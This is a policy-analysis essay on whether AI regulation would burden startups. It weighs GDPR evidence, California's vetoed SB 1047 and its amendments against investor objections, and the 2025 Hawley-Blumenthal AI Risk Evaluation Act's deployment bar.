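Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018. Websites depend on outside suppliers for services such as advertising, video and visitor statistics, and a visitor's browser connects to those suppliers when it loads a page. The researchers visited each site repeatedly as if from France and recorded which suppliers it used before and after the law took effect.

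| Change from before GDPR | After one week | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all suppliers | Down 15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all suppliers | Up 17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising suppliers | Down 24% | Down 6% |
| Concentration among advertising suppliers | Up 25% | Up 6% |

When websites cut back on suppliers, they were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and most of the gains in market share went to Google and Facebook. This happened whether or not a site asked visitors for consent, so the websites, rather than their users, seem to have made the choice. Small suppliers lost business partly because their customers were cautious. A website that fears a fine has reason to choose a supplier with better compliance or a better product, and may expect both from a large company.

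The return to normal by the end of the year weakens the case that GDPR entrenched these companies, but it is hard to interpret. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have concluded that they could return to their old suppliers. Some concentration persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, and that fits this explanation. The number of suppliers per website had also been growing for years, which could have hidden a lasting effect. Johnson and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected websites to help them separate these possibilities, so they put more weight on the first week's results. They also found that the use of suppliers offering privacy tools more than doubled, so the law created a market for some companies while shrinking it for others.

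### How many apps did GDPR kill?

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) claims a much larger effect from GDPR. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and cut the arrival of new ones by 47%.

The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of total usage. The loss of new apps matters more, because the number that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of all new apps. It should have held up if GDPR had discouraged only bad ideas. Janßen and colleagues infer that developers cannot tell beforehand which apps will succeed, so a rule that stops half of them also stops many good ones. They estimate a long-run loss to consumers of about a third, without counting any benefit from better privacy.

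Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had probably removed many of the apps. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and then began its first large removal of outdated ones. The Play Store lost almost 117,000 apps on a single day in March 2018, before GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store's total did not drop in the same way.

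The Oxford reply is convincing about the apps that left. Janßen and colleagues admit that they could not find a part of the world the law did not affect, and their comparison by country does little to support their case. In the year after GDPR, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did between 38% and 50% of those from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. However, apps that asked for sensitive personal information were almost twice as likely to leave within one quarter as apps that did not, as one would expect if privacy law played some part.

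Google's clear-out is a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, because the number of new apps on Apple's store also fell by about half. In a survey of 650 developers in Germany, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already built. GDPR therefore probably discouraged some new products, but it probably drove out much less than a third of existing apps. Many apps come from hobbyists or from firms that publish dozens of them, so these figures are poor evidence of how many startups failed.

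Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in European and American technology companies and found that the European companies raised less money after GDPR took effect. Describing this result, Johnson and colleagues say only that the law "coincided with" lower investment. An unusually good year for American startups could produce the same gap, and investors may have held back only until they understood the law. But a startup that needs money in the meantime can fail, even if investors' fears later turn out to be wrong.

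### Staying below the threshold

Lawmakers usually protect small firms by exempting them, and most AI laws do so. But companies may then avoid growing large enough to lose the exemption, as Frazier warned about state privacy laws.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied how labour rules affect innovation in France, where many of these rules begin when a company has 50 employees. They found that companies just below 50 employees were less likely to innovate than slightly smaller ones. These companies also responded to rising demand for their products with less innovation than other companies did. This may be because a successful new product would require them to hire more people and reach 50. Using a model of the whole economy, the economists estimated that the rules lowered innovation in France by about 5%. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions,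 but the dip in innovation just below 50 employees is visible in the data.

The French result supports the investors' worry about thresholds, but only for companies close to one. A firm with ten employees has little reason to think about a rule that starts at 50, and the same is true of a startup that spends $1 million on training and a rule that starts at 10^26 FLOPs. An AI company slightly above the threshold could avoid the rule by training a slightly smaller model. It would gain little from doing so if the rule required only a published safety plan, but a lot if the rule meant an open-ended wait. Lawmakers can reduce this incentive by adding duties in stages as companies or models get bigger.

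### How far the evidence applies to frontier AI

GDPR affected millions of small businesses because almost every business holds personal data, whereas a rule limited to frontier models would affect only a few well-funded developers. The results for apps and website suppliers are therefore weak evidence against such a rule, though they are a warning about broader AI laws, such as one that covers every company using AI in hiring.

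The device studies fit frontier developers better, since a device company also spends heavily before it can sell anything. But the average device in Stern's data took 18 months to win approval, while a review of an AI model might last 30 days. Under Stern's formula, a 30-day wait costs about 1% of the money already invested, or $1 million on a $100 million model, plus the company's running costs during the wait.

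But AI models also go out of date faster. The first device of its type had the market to itself for 3.8 years on average, so an extra 7.2 months of waiting equaled about 16% of that period. If a new AI model stays ahead of its rivals for six months, a 30-day review is also about 16% of that lead. The company would lose that share of its lead only if its rivals did not have to wait too, for instance because they were abroad or below the threshold. If every competitor's model waited 30 days, the leader would reach the market later but keep its lead.

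The pioneers in the two industries are also different. Incumbents have the money to train the largest models, so they would probably be the first to go through a new AI review and suffer most from unclear requirements. If the regulator published what it had learned, startups could follow a clearer path, as later device makers did. If it kept its criteria private, only companies that had already been through review would know what officials wanted, and Rogers's results suggest that this would put inexperienced firms at a disadvantage. Publishing the criteria might help startups more than shortening the deadline.

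The benefit that Grennan and Town found in testing may be smaller for AI. A doctor choosing a stent wants to know whether it works, and can learn that from the trial. A company buying access to an AI model can try it on its own work for a few dollars. Many of the tests proposed for frontier models are instead meant to detect dangers to other people, such as help with making a biological weapon. The public has a strong interest in the results, but most customers would not pay more for a model because it had passed.

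Customers could still favour incumbents because of legal risk, as websites did in 2018. Under GDPR, a website could be fined for sharing visitors' data unlawfully with a supplier. A hospital or bank would face a similar risk if an AI law made it responsible for the safety of a model it had bought, and it might well decide that Google or Microsoft was the safest choice. Customers have much less reason to avoid a startup if the law puts the duties on the developer alone.

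## California's SB 1047: would startups have been covered?

After the 2023 proposals stalled in Congress, California came close to regulating frontier models itself. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced Senate Bill 1047 on February 7, 2024. The Assembly passed it on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Y Combinator, a16z, NVCA and Engine opposed the bill, largely because they expected it to hurt startups, but Wiener insisted that it did not apply to them.

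Wiener was mostly right about coverage. When the investors wrote their letters, no company had released a model large enough for the bill to cover, and a startup could have been covered later only if it spent very large sums on computing for a single model. But several of the investors' other objections were sound, and Wiener's August amendments addressed most of them.

### What the final bill required

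The final text of SB 1047, printed in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 FLOPs to train and whose training computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning one (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOPs costing more than $10 million. The bill's duties fell on the "developer", the company that did training on either scale.

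SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write and publish a safety protocol, leaving out trade secrets and anything that might endanger the public. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm" and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harms were disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They did not include harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

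The bill would also have required developers to send the state attorney general a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior executive, to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year.

SB 1047 required developers to have a safety plan and test their models, but not to get a licence, permit or other approval before release. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but they made that judgement themselves, and the attorney general could challenge it only in court.

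### How the bill changed

Wiener's early versions of the bill covered more models. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the bill at first covered any model trained with at least 10^26 FLOPs, and also any model likely to match what that much computing would have produced in 2024. Startups had good reason to fear the second condition, because cheaper models would have met it each year as training methods improved. By early June, Wiener had dropped that condition and added the $100 million minimum. Mowshowitz thought this severely weakened the bill, and his safety concern had some merit, because the new definition didn't depend on what a model could do.

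The early text also set a very demanding standard. The California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that a model had a "hazardous capability" if it made one of the listed disasters significantly easier to bring about, even if the danger appeared only after further training. A developer that wanted an exemption from most of the duties had to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had such a capability. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Amended / Bill* (2024) shows that Wiener replaced that phrase on June 5 with a duty to "provide reasonable assurance".

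Later in June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an official analysis that strongly favoured the bill, proposed further changes, and the committee abolished the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that developers would have to certify that a model was harmless before training it, and so before anyone could test it. The committee agreed that this was confusing.

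Another of the committee's amendments came much closer to pre-approval. From January 1, 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The same analysis said the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime", which was true in that no official would have made the decision. But a developer refused by every accredited auditor could not have released its model. The final text dropped the certificate and kept only the yearly audit.

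The largest set of changes came in August. Calvin explains them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table shows the changes that mattered most to the dispute about startups.

| Subject | Bill before the August amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning that made a company a developer | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, at any cost | The same, and a cost above $10 million |
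| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Yearly filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no mention of perjury |
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a board of nine |
| Prices | Developers had to publish a uniform price list | No rule |

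The pricing rule would have affected startups as customers. It was meant to stop developers and cloud companies from favouring some buyers over others, which should have suited small firms, but Calvin reports that both startups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences.

At least one amendment broadened the bill's restrictions. The law firm Foley (2024) noted that the July text restricted commercial and public use but did not mention private use, so a developer might have been able to run a dangerous model internally. The final text covered any use other than training, evaluation and legal compliance.

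### What the opponents wrote

Y Combinator and about 140 startups sent their objections in June. Wiener (2024) answered on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, which quoted several of them, including the claim that courts might apply the bill to Google's search algorithm. The bill did define artificial intelligence broadly, and a16z later complained about this too. But the broad definition would have done little harm, because the bill covered a model only if it also met thresholds of 10^26 FLOPs and $100 million of computing, which courts could not have overlooked.

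Y Combinator also argued that the bill would not cover companies outside California, which would give developers a reason to leave. Wiener replied that it applied to every developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out on August 2 that the bill contained no such provision. The final text doesn't either, so Wiener was describing what he intended. Even so, a developer that moved to Texas and kept selling to Californians would have had to persuade a court that the law did not apply to it.

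Wiener complained that he had approached Y Combinator in 2023 and had still received no detailed proposal from Y Combinator or a16z. The August letter from a16z, signed by Jai Ramaswamy, urged him to reconsider the perjury clause but suggested no new wording for any part of the bill.

Engine (2024), by contrast, accepted on August 6 that the bill would have applied at that time to only a very small handful of developers, but argued that startups would suffer indirectly because fewer models would be available. It made the same argument in New York a year later. This is the most plausible case that the bill would have hurt ordinary startups, because most of them use or modify models that others have built. But Engine did not estimate the size of the effect, and Wiener noted that the large developers had already publicly promised to do the safety testing.

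Engine also objected that developers would have to certify safety before training, which it called "guesswork at best". This objection was partly out of date, because the June amendments had removed the exemption that depended on such certification. But the June text still required developers to specify their tests in advance, which is hard to do for a model that does not yet exist. The August amendments instead required them to record the tests before release.

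NVCA (2024) wrote to the Assembly on the same day as Engine, but criticized an outdated version of the bill. It quoted the "reasonably exclude" standard, which Wiener had replaced two months earlier, and placed the Frontier Model Division in the department that had housed it before the June amendments. It also claimed that the bill dealt with "any kind of foreseeable harm", when the bill was limited to disasters. NVCA's *Request for Veto* (2024), sent to Newsom on September 12, repeated the warnings about cost, uncertainty and liability. It cited no clauses and did not mention that the legislature had amended the bill since the earlier letter.

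### Money raised and money spent on training

The a16z letter is the most detailed of the opponents' letters, and its first claim is that the bill would have applied to startups. Ramaswamy wrote that the $100 million threshold was "largely meaningless" because even early-stage AI startups had training costs that "routinely exceed" it. As evidence, he cited the many startups, including several funded by a16z, that had raised well over $100 million from investors to pay for training.

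The amount a startup has raised does not show that the bill would have covered it. The bill's threshold was based on the cost of the computing used to train one model, while a startup's funding also has to pay for staff, failed experiments, earlier and later models, and the computers that serve its customers. To be covered, a company with $150 million in the bank would have had to spend two-thirds of it on a single training run. Ramaswamy noted elsewhere in the letter that well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on computing. That makes such a run more plausible for a company that has raised $500 million, but still not routine for early-stage companies.

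NVCA's figures point the other way. Its August letter reported that more than 850 AI startups in California had raised $31 billion so far in 2024:

$31 billion ÷ 850 ≈ $36 million each

If the average startup had spent all the money it raised that year on one training run, it would have had little more than a third of the cost of training a covered model. A typical startup raised even less, because a few very large investments pull the average up.

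The training run also had to use more than 10^26 FLOPs. Wiener wrote in July that no model released so far had used that much, and the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced ones had used about a tenth of that. So in the summer of 2024, the bill would not have covered any released model, from a startup or anyone else.

Wiener also overstated his case when he wrote that the bill applied to "only large labs, not startups". Some startups could in principle have been covered because, as a16z correctly said, the bill had no exemption for young or small companies. A two-year-old company with thirty employees and a billion dollars from investors would have had the same duties as Google if it trained a model of the same size.

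### Companies that modify a model

Ramaswamy next argued that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". This was literally correct in July, when the definition set a minimum of 3 × 10^25 FLOPs for fine-tuning but no minimum cost. The law firm Orrick (2024) described the July text in the same way. But the minimum amount of computing would cost about $42 million, at $2 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

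To show how quickly the law's coverage would grow, a16z counted the models above this threshold. Citing estimates of training compute from the research group Epoch AI, it found at least three: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. Sixteen months earlier there had been none. Because training compute was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, a16z expected the number of covered models to at least triple within a year.

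The letter counted models against the wrong threshold. All three are base models, which their developers trained from scratch, and the bill's threshold for those was 10^26 FLOPs. The lower threshold applied only to the extra computing used to fine-tune a model that was already covered. No released model had reached 10^26 FLOPs, so there was no covered model to fine-tune. The correct count was zero, and a threefold increase would still have left it at zero. The letter also cited the growing number of models above 10^23 FLOPs, which is a thousandth of the threshold for a base model.

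Modifying a covered model would not by itself have made a startup subject to SB 1047, although the letter claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified one "in any way". The letter based this on the definition of a "covered model derivative", which included copies altered without fine-tuning and set no threshold. But the bill placed its duties on developers, and both the June text and the final one defined a developer as a person who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with computing above the threshold. A startup that connected a covered model to its own medical database would have made a derivative without becoming a developer, and the company that trained the original model would have kept the duties for that derivative.

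That arrangement protected startups but burdened the original developer. The Assembly committee doubted that a company could be responsible for a model after others had fine-tuned it with nearly a third as much computing as its original training took. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens at most. On these figures, the fine-tuning text would be about one 65-millionth of the training text.

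A developer facing that responsibility might decide not to publish its weights, so Engine's indirect argument was stronger than a16z's direct one. The August amendments helped by limiting the original developer's responsibility to harms that its own model had caused or materially enabled. If a criminal could have built something just as dangerous without the model, the developer would not have been liable.

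### Perjury

Before August, the bill required a senior executive to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted. Y Combinator wrongly told founders that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Perjury means lying under oath, and as Wiener correctly said, it does not include honest mistakes or failed predictions.

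Ramaswamy made a more careful version of the argument. He accepted that perjury requires deliberate conduct, but said executives would have to swear to matters of judgement, such as how large a harm the model might "reasonably" cause. He argued that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the filings less useful to the state. He cited research on financial reports which found that analysts make worse decisions once companies disclose more than a certain amount. This is a reasonable objection to the clause, but it would have concerned very few startups, since only developers of covered models would have had to sign.

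Ramaswamy wrote in the letter that developers would have to certify the risks of their products before putting them on sale, and called this unprecedented for software. The letter was wrong about the timing, because the June text and the final text both allowed a developer to file up to 30 days after release.

Wiener removed the perjury clause in August, so the bill no longer created any new crime. Calvin says the change brought the bill into line with existing law on filing false documents with a public agency, under which an executive who lied to the attorney general could still have been prosecuted.

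### New liability and penalties

Wiener told the investors that the bill created less liability than already existed. Anyone harmed by a model could sue its developer under ordinary law, he wrote, while SB 1047 allowed only the attorney general to sue, and only if a developer neglected its duties and "a catastrophe then occurs". The comparison is misleading because the bill added its duties to existing law, so a16z was right that covered developers would face new liability.

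Wiener also described the conditions for a lawsuit too narrowly. The June version of the bill would have let the attorney general seek damages or a shutdown order after any harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and seek civil penalties without either. The August amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, but an injury to one person would still have been enough.

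Ramaswamy argued that software companies currently have little liability because their contracts with customers usually rule out claims for purely financial loss. His account of existing law overlooked that a contract binds only the people who sign it. Most victims of a biological attack or a failed power grid would have no contract with the developer, and their losses would not be purely financial.

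The letter gave the size of the penalties correctly. For a first violation, a court could fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and for a later one, up to 30%. For the cheapest covered model, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The NVCA letter used an earlier formula, based on all development costs except labour.

Penalties of this kind would have been harder on a startup than on an incumbent. The GDPR's maximum fine depends on a company's revenue, but SB 1047 tied the maximum to the model, so a startup with no revenue could have owed as much as Google for the same violation. A startup that had raised $300 million could have lost a tenth of it to a $30 million fine. The August amendments made a fine less likely but did not remove this disadvantage.

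The June text also let the attorney general ask a court to order a developer to shut down or delete a model, but only in cases of harm or imminent danger. Ramaswamy warned, without mentioning this limit, that startups relying on such a model might lose access overnight, which is a fair point about the customers of covered developers. The final bill no longer named shutdown and deletion as remedies, but it still allowed injunctions, which could have had the same effect.

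Several of a16z's complaints about drafting were correct, and the amendments dealt with them:

- The bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by saying that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The final text used "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for a long time, and listed factors for judging it.
- Competitors might have used California's public records law to obtain a developer's safety reports. The final text exempted the copies sent to the attorney general.
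- The shutdown duty was not limited to models under the developer's control, which mattered to companies that publish their weights. The final text added that limit.

### Would the thresholds have reached startups later?

The investors' forecast is harder to dismiss than their account of 2024. Ramaswamy called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover a large number of startups. He based this on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. Engine made a similar point about the falling price of computing.

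Falling prices would in fact have had the opposite effect, because of the $100 million minimum. The cost of a training run is:

cost = training compute ÷ operations per chip-hour × price per chip-hour

A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOPs a second completes 1.44 × 10^18 in an hour, so 10^26 FLOPs take about 69 million chip-hours. The table shows how the cost of that computation changes as the price of a chip-hour falls.

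| Illustrative price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOPs | Cost of 10^26 FLOPs | Smallest training run the bill would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $28 million | $278 million | 10^26 FLOPs |
| $2.00 | $14 million | $139 million | 10^26 FLOPs |
| $1.00 | $7 million | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOPs |
| $0.50 | $3.5 million | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 FLOPs |

Once the price falls below $1.44, a developer can exceed 10^26 FLOPs for less than $100 million, so the bill would not have covered it. Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones. The bill would have raised the $100 million threshold each year in line with consumer prices, so inflation would not have brought companies under it either.

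Ramaswamy compared the thresholds to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. The comparison is a good warning about rules based only on the number of operations, including the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. It does not fit SB 1047, which also set a minimum cost of $100 million, because models that became cheaper to train than that would not be covered.

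Companies could still have come under the bill by spending more, and a16z's own figures partly support its forecast. If the computing used to train a leading model grows by a factor of 4.1 a year and the price of computing halves every two years, spending on each model grows by a factor of about 2.9 a year. A company that spent $10 million on a training run in 2024 and kept pace would have passed $100 million a little over two years later. The number of covered developers would probably have risen, and some might have been young companies. But each would have found investors willing to pay more than $100 million for the computing behind one model, unlike the small teams without lawyers on whose behalf the venture capitalists were writing.

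Counting models above 10^26 FLOPs would exaggerate the bill's reach, because one developer may release several such models and some of them will cost less than $100 million as prices fall. The three models a16z listed came from Google, Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI began as a startup, but by 2024 it was a partner of Microsoft and one of the companies a16z accused of seeking protection from competition.

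From 2027, the Frontier Model Division would also have had the power to revise the FLOP thresholds. Ramaswamy wrote that the bill put no "guardrails" on this power, but it required the division to follow the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to target the models posing the greatest risk. Only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum. If the division had cut the threshold for base models to 10^24 FLOPs, a startup that spent $1.4 million on such a model would still have been exempt.

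The objection was sound for fine-tuning. The July text set no minimum cost for it, so from 2027 the division could have lowered the compute threshold for fine-tuning to, for example, 10^23 FLOPs. That much computing costs about $140,000 at $2 an hour, which many startups that adapt other companies' models could afford. The August amendments closed this gap with the $10 million minimum, which no agency could change. At that rate, $10 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOPs, far more than a small company needs to adapt a model to medical records or legal documents.

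Engine saw a risk that regulators might keep raising the threshold to follow the newest models, or that lawmakers might lower it because developers could do more with less computing. Raising it would have helped startups by exempting older and cheaper models. Lowering the dollar minimum would have hurt them, but it would have required a new vote of the legislature, which could pass a stricter law with or without SB 1047.

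### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His objection to its coverage was nearly the opposite of the investors'. He argued in his veto message that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

The $100 million minimum training cost exposed the bill to Newsom's objection. The Assembly committee had already warned that if models trained with 10^26 FLOPs turned out to be dangerous and became cheap to train, the legislature would have to lower the minimum. The minimum kept startups out of the bill, but it would also have exempted any dangerous model built cheaply. To fully answer Newsom's objection, a law would have had to cover some of those cheaper models, and therefore more small companies.

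Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). In 2025, Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, which became law.

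## The 2025 Senate bill to bar untested models from release

On September 29, 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which would make developers of the largest models take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them. A developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill is narrower than the licensing system the two senators outlined in 2023 and would not require anyone to hold a licence.

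The Senate has not acted on the bill. Bill tracker Legisletter's page *S. 2938* lists nothing after the bill went to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. But it contains a complete deployment bar in a few short clauses, so it is possible to work out how such a bar would affect a startup.

### Which companies the bill covers

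The bill applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It binds anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use across state or national borders. A company is covered as soon as it takes steps to start a training run of that size. The bill does not exempt small or young companies.

S. 2938 has no counterpart to SB 1047's $100 million minimum cost, so it would cover more companies as chips got cheaper. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOPs cost about $139 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost at the end of the bill's seven-year term would be:

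$139 million ÷ 2^(7/2) ≈ $12 million

Many startups can raise $12 million, so the investors' warning that compute thresholds would soon cover small companies would probably have come true under this bill, though it was wrong about SB 1047. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup*, the investor Guido Appenzeller calls this kind of law a "time bomb".

Congress would keep control of the threshold. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. That would protect startups from an agency that wants to lower the threshold, but it would also stop a sympathetic agency from raising it as chips get cheaper.

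The bill's failure to define "substantially modifies" is a more immediate problem. The final SB 1047 set minimum amounts of computing and spending for fine-tuning, but S. 2938 sets none. Suppose a ten-person company downloads a published model above the threshold in S. 2938 and spends $50,000 training it further on medical records. A court might decide that the change was too small to count, but the company would have to pay a lawyer for an opinion and would risk $1 million a day if the opinion was wrong. The company also could not rely on the original developer's participation in the bill's evaluation program, because the ban applies separately to each person who deploys a model.

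The bill probably wouldn't cover a company that only buys access to a model and builds a product on it, since the company doesn't modify the model. But the bill defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", which might describe the product too. The senators could have removed most of these doubts by copying California's minimums for fine-tuning.

### Taking part or passing

Press accounts differed on what the bill would require before release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model would have to meet the bill's "required safety criteria". Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, a critical article in a libertarian magazine, said developers would submit information for "testing and approval". Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* said developers could not deploy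 a model until they had complied with the programme's requirements. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, mentioned only a duty to submit product information before release.

The wording of the bill supports Axios and the senator's office. It requires developers to participate in the programme and to provide, on request, the materials officials need to run it, and it bars developers who don't comply from deploying their models. It sets no pass mark and gives the Energy Department no power to reject a model. The programme would "offer" testing, send the developer a formal report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them. A developer that met its duties could release a model without violating the bill, even if the report identified serious risks.

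A pass mark would also make little sense given the bill's definitions. The tests would collect data on how likely a model is to be involved in an "adverse AI incident", which covers weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but also the erosion of economic competition and "healthy labor markets". The term also covers loss of control, including any case in which a system "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, as almost every chatbot has at some point. Few models could pass a test on all of these, though researchers could usefully study them all.

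S. 2938 is therefore a deployment bar and not pre-approval. But it might work like pre-approval in practice, because the bill doesn't say what counts as participating. The department might count a developer as participating once it has joined the programme and handed over its model, or only once the department has finished its tests. The bill sets no deadline for those tests, and its list of materials that officials may request is open-ended, so an official who wanted to stop a model could keep asking for more. The developer could sue over the delay, but the model might have lost its commercial value by the time the case ended.

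Reason quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". This misdescribes the department's legal powers, but it is a fair warning about the missing deadline.

The bill would also require the energy secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", and outline proposals for automatic monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The programme would also develop options, which could include nationalisation, for dealing with superintelligence, meaning AI that could match or exceed people at most tasks and might escape their control. The secretary would update the plan every year until the programme ended after seven years, unless Congress renewed it.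 Since the department would have 90 days to set the programme up, the first plan might be based on only nine months of testing.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) acknowledges that the bill would not give the department regulatory oversight of developers, but calls it "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly become active regulation. That outcome is not certain, since only Congress could enact the plan, but some supporters hope for it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from a research institute concerned with human extinction from AI, praises the bill as a precedent for "imposing costs, even small ones, on AI development when necessary". An investor who opposes licensing therefore has a reasonable motive to oppose this bill, even though it does not require a licence.

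### What a covered startup would go through

Suppose the startup from the 2023 example, which has $300 million in the bank and spends $20 million a month, has just trained a model using slightly more than 10^26 FLOPs.

Paperwork would not be a startup's main difficulty under the bill, which charges no fee and requires no outside audit or written safety plan. A few engineers would have to prepare files, answer questions and help the testers run the model. Sharing the training data might take the most work. Training a model on 33 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, uses more than 130 terabytes of text, and the startup may have licensed some of it under contracts that forbid sharing.

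Delay could cost the startup far more. As under the 2023 proposals, it could not know how many months to plan for. Chemical Facility Security News notes that the bill provides no new funding, so the department would have to pay for testers and computers from its existing budget. If several companies submitted models at once, some would probably have to wait, and the bill gives small companies no priority.

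Two features of the bill affect how much the wait would hurt the startup. A company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start training, so the startup could try to enrol early and let officials test unfinished versions, which might leave little testing for the end. The bill also defines deployment as giving access to people outside the developer's custody, so a company could use its own model internally while it waited. MIRI considers this a safety gap. It would also favour incumbents, since a company with tens of thousands of engineers can get far more work out of an unreleased model than a startup with thirty employees can.

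The fine would also favour incumbents. Releasing a model early would be profitable only if it earned more than the minimum fine of $1 million a day, which a new company's first product rarely does. An incumbent that expected $20 million a day from a new model could pay the minimum and keep $19 million. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could fine the incumbent much more, but a startup would face the same minimum as Google, whether it released a model too soon or withheld materials.

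The bill could also put trade secrets at risk, because the department could ask for the model's code, training data, weights and design. The weights of its only model are probably the startup's most valuable asset. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, and the Energy Department has protected nuclear weapons designs for decades. S. 2938 adds nothing to these protections. It doesn't say who may see the files, where the department must keep them or when it must delete them. It also encourages third-party assessments but doesn't bar assessors who work for a competitor. The bill would allow but not require testing on the startup's own computers, which would be safer.

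Some of the testing would be classified. A company that sells software to the military is likely to have employees with the security clearances needed to discuss classified results, but a young startup may have none. The bill does not explain how a startup without cleared employees would learn what the testers had found.

Most of these burdens come from omissions in the bill. A 30-day limit on testing would cap how much a developer loses by waiting, and rules on storing weights would address much of the risk to the developer's secrets.

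### A rule for a handful of companies?

The bill's supporters presented it as a rule for the largest developers. Hawley's press release referred to the risks created by "Big Tech companies". MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who welcomed guardrails for developers "at the highest level". Reason, which opposed the bill, also named OpenAI and xAI as examples of the companies it would cover. This description broadly matched who was training such models in 2025. It is more doubtful for companies that modify those models, and for companies that might later cross the threshold for much less money.

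Neither a16z nor Engine appears to have taken a public position on S. 2938. The reports in Axios, Nextgov and Reason, and FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, quote no venture firm or startup group. Any account of how the investors would have judged the bill is therefore an inference from what they have said about similar rules.

Matt Perault of a16z had answered the "handful of companies" argument three weeks before the bill appeared, in the podcast he recorded with Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs. Perault said that people often tell him not to worry about a framework because it applies to only three or five companies, but that a16z does not want so few companies at the frontier. He is right that a rule written for today's leaders will also apply to companies that do not exist yet, but he did not dispute the number. McCune's example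 in the podcast was five people in a garage facing rules made for "a thousand person compliance teams". A company that small could modify a model, but it could hardly train one of this size.

a16z also has a financial interest in the outcome because it owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI. In its first years, the bill would have delayed those two companies far more often than the young companies a16z usually argues on behalf of.

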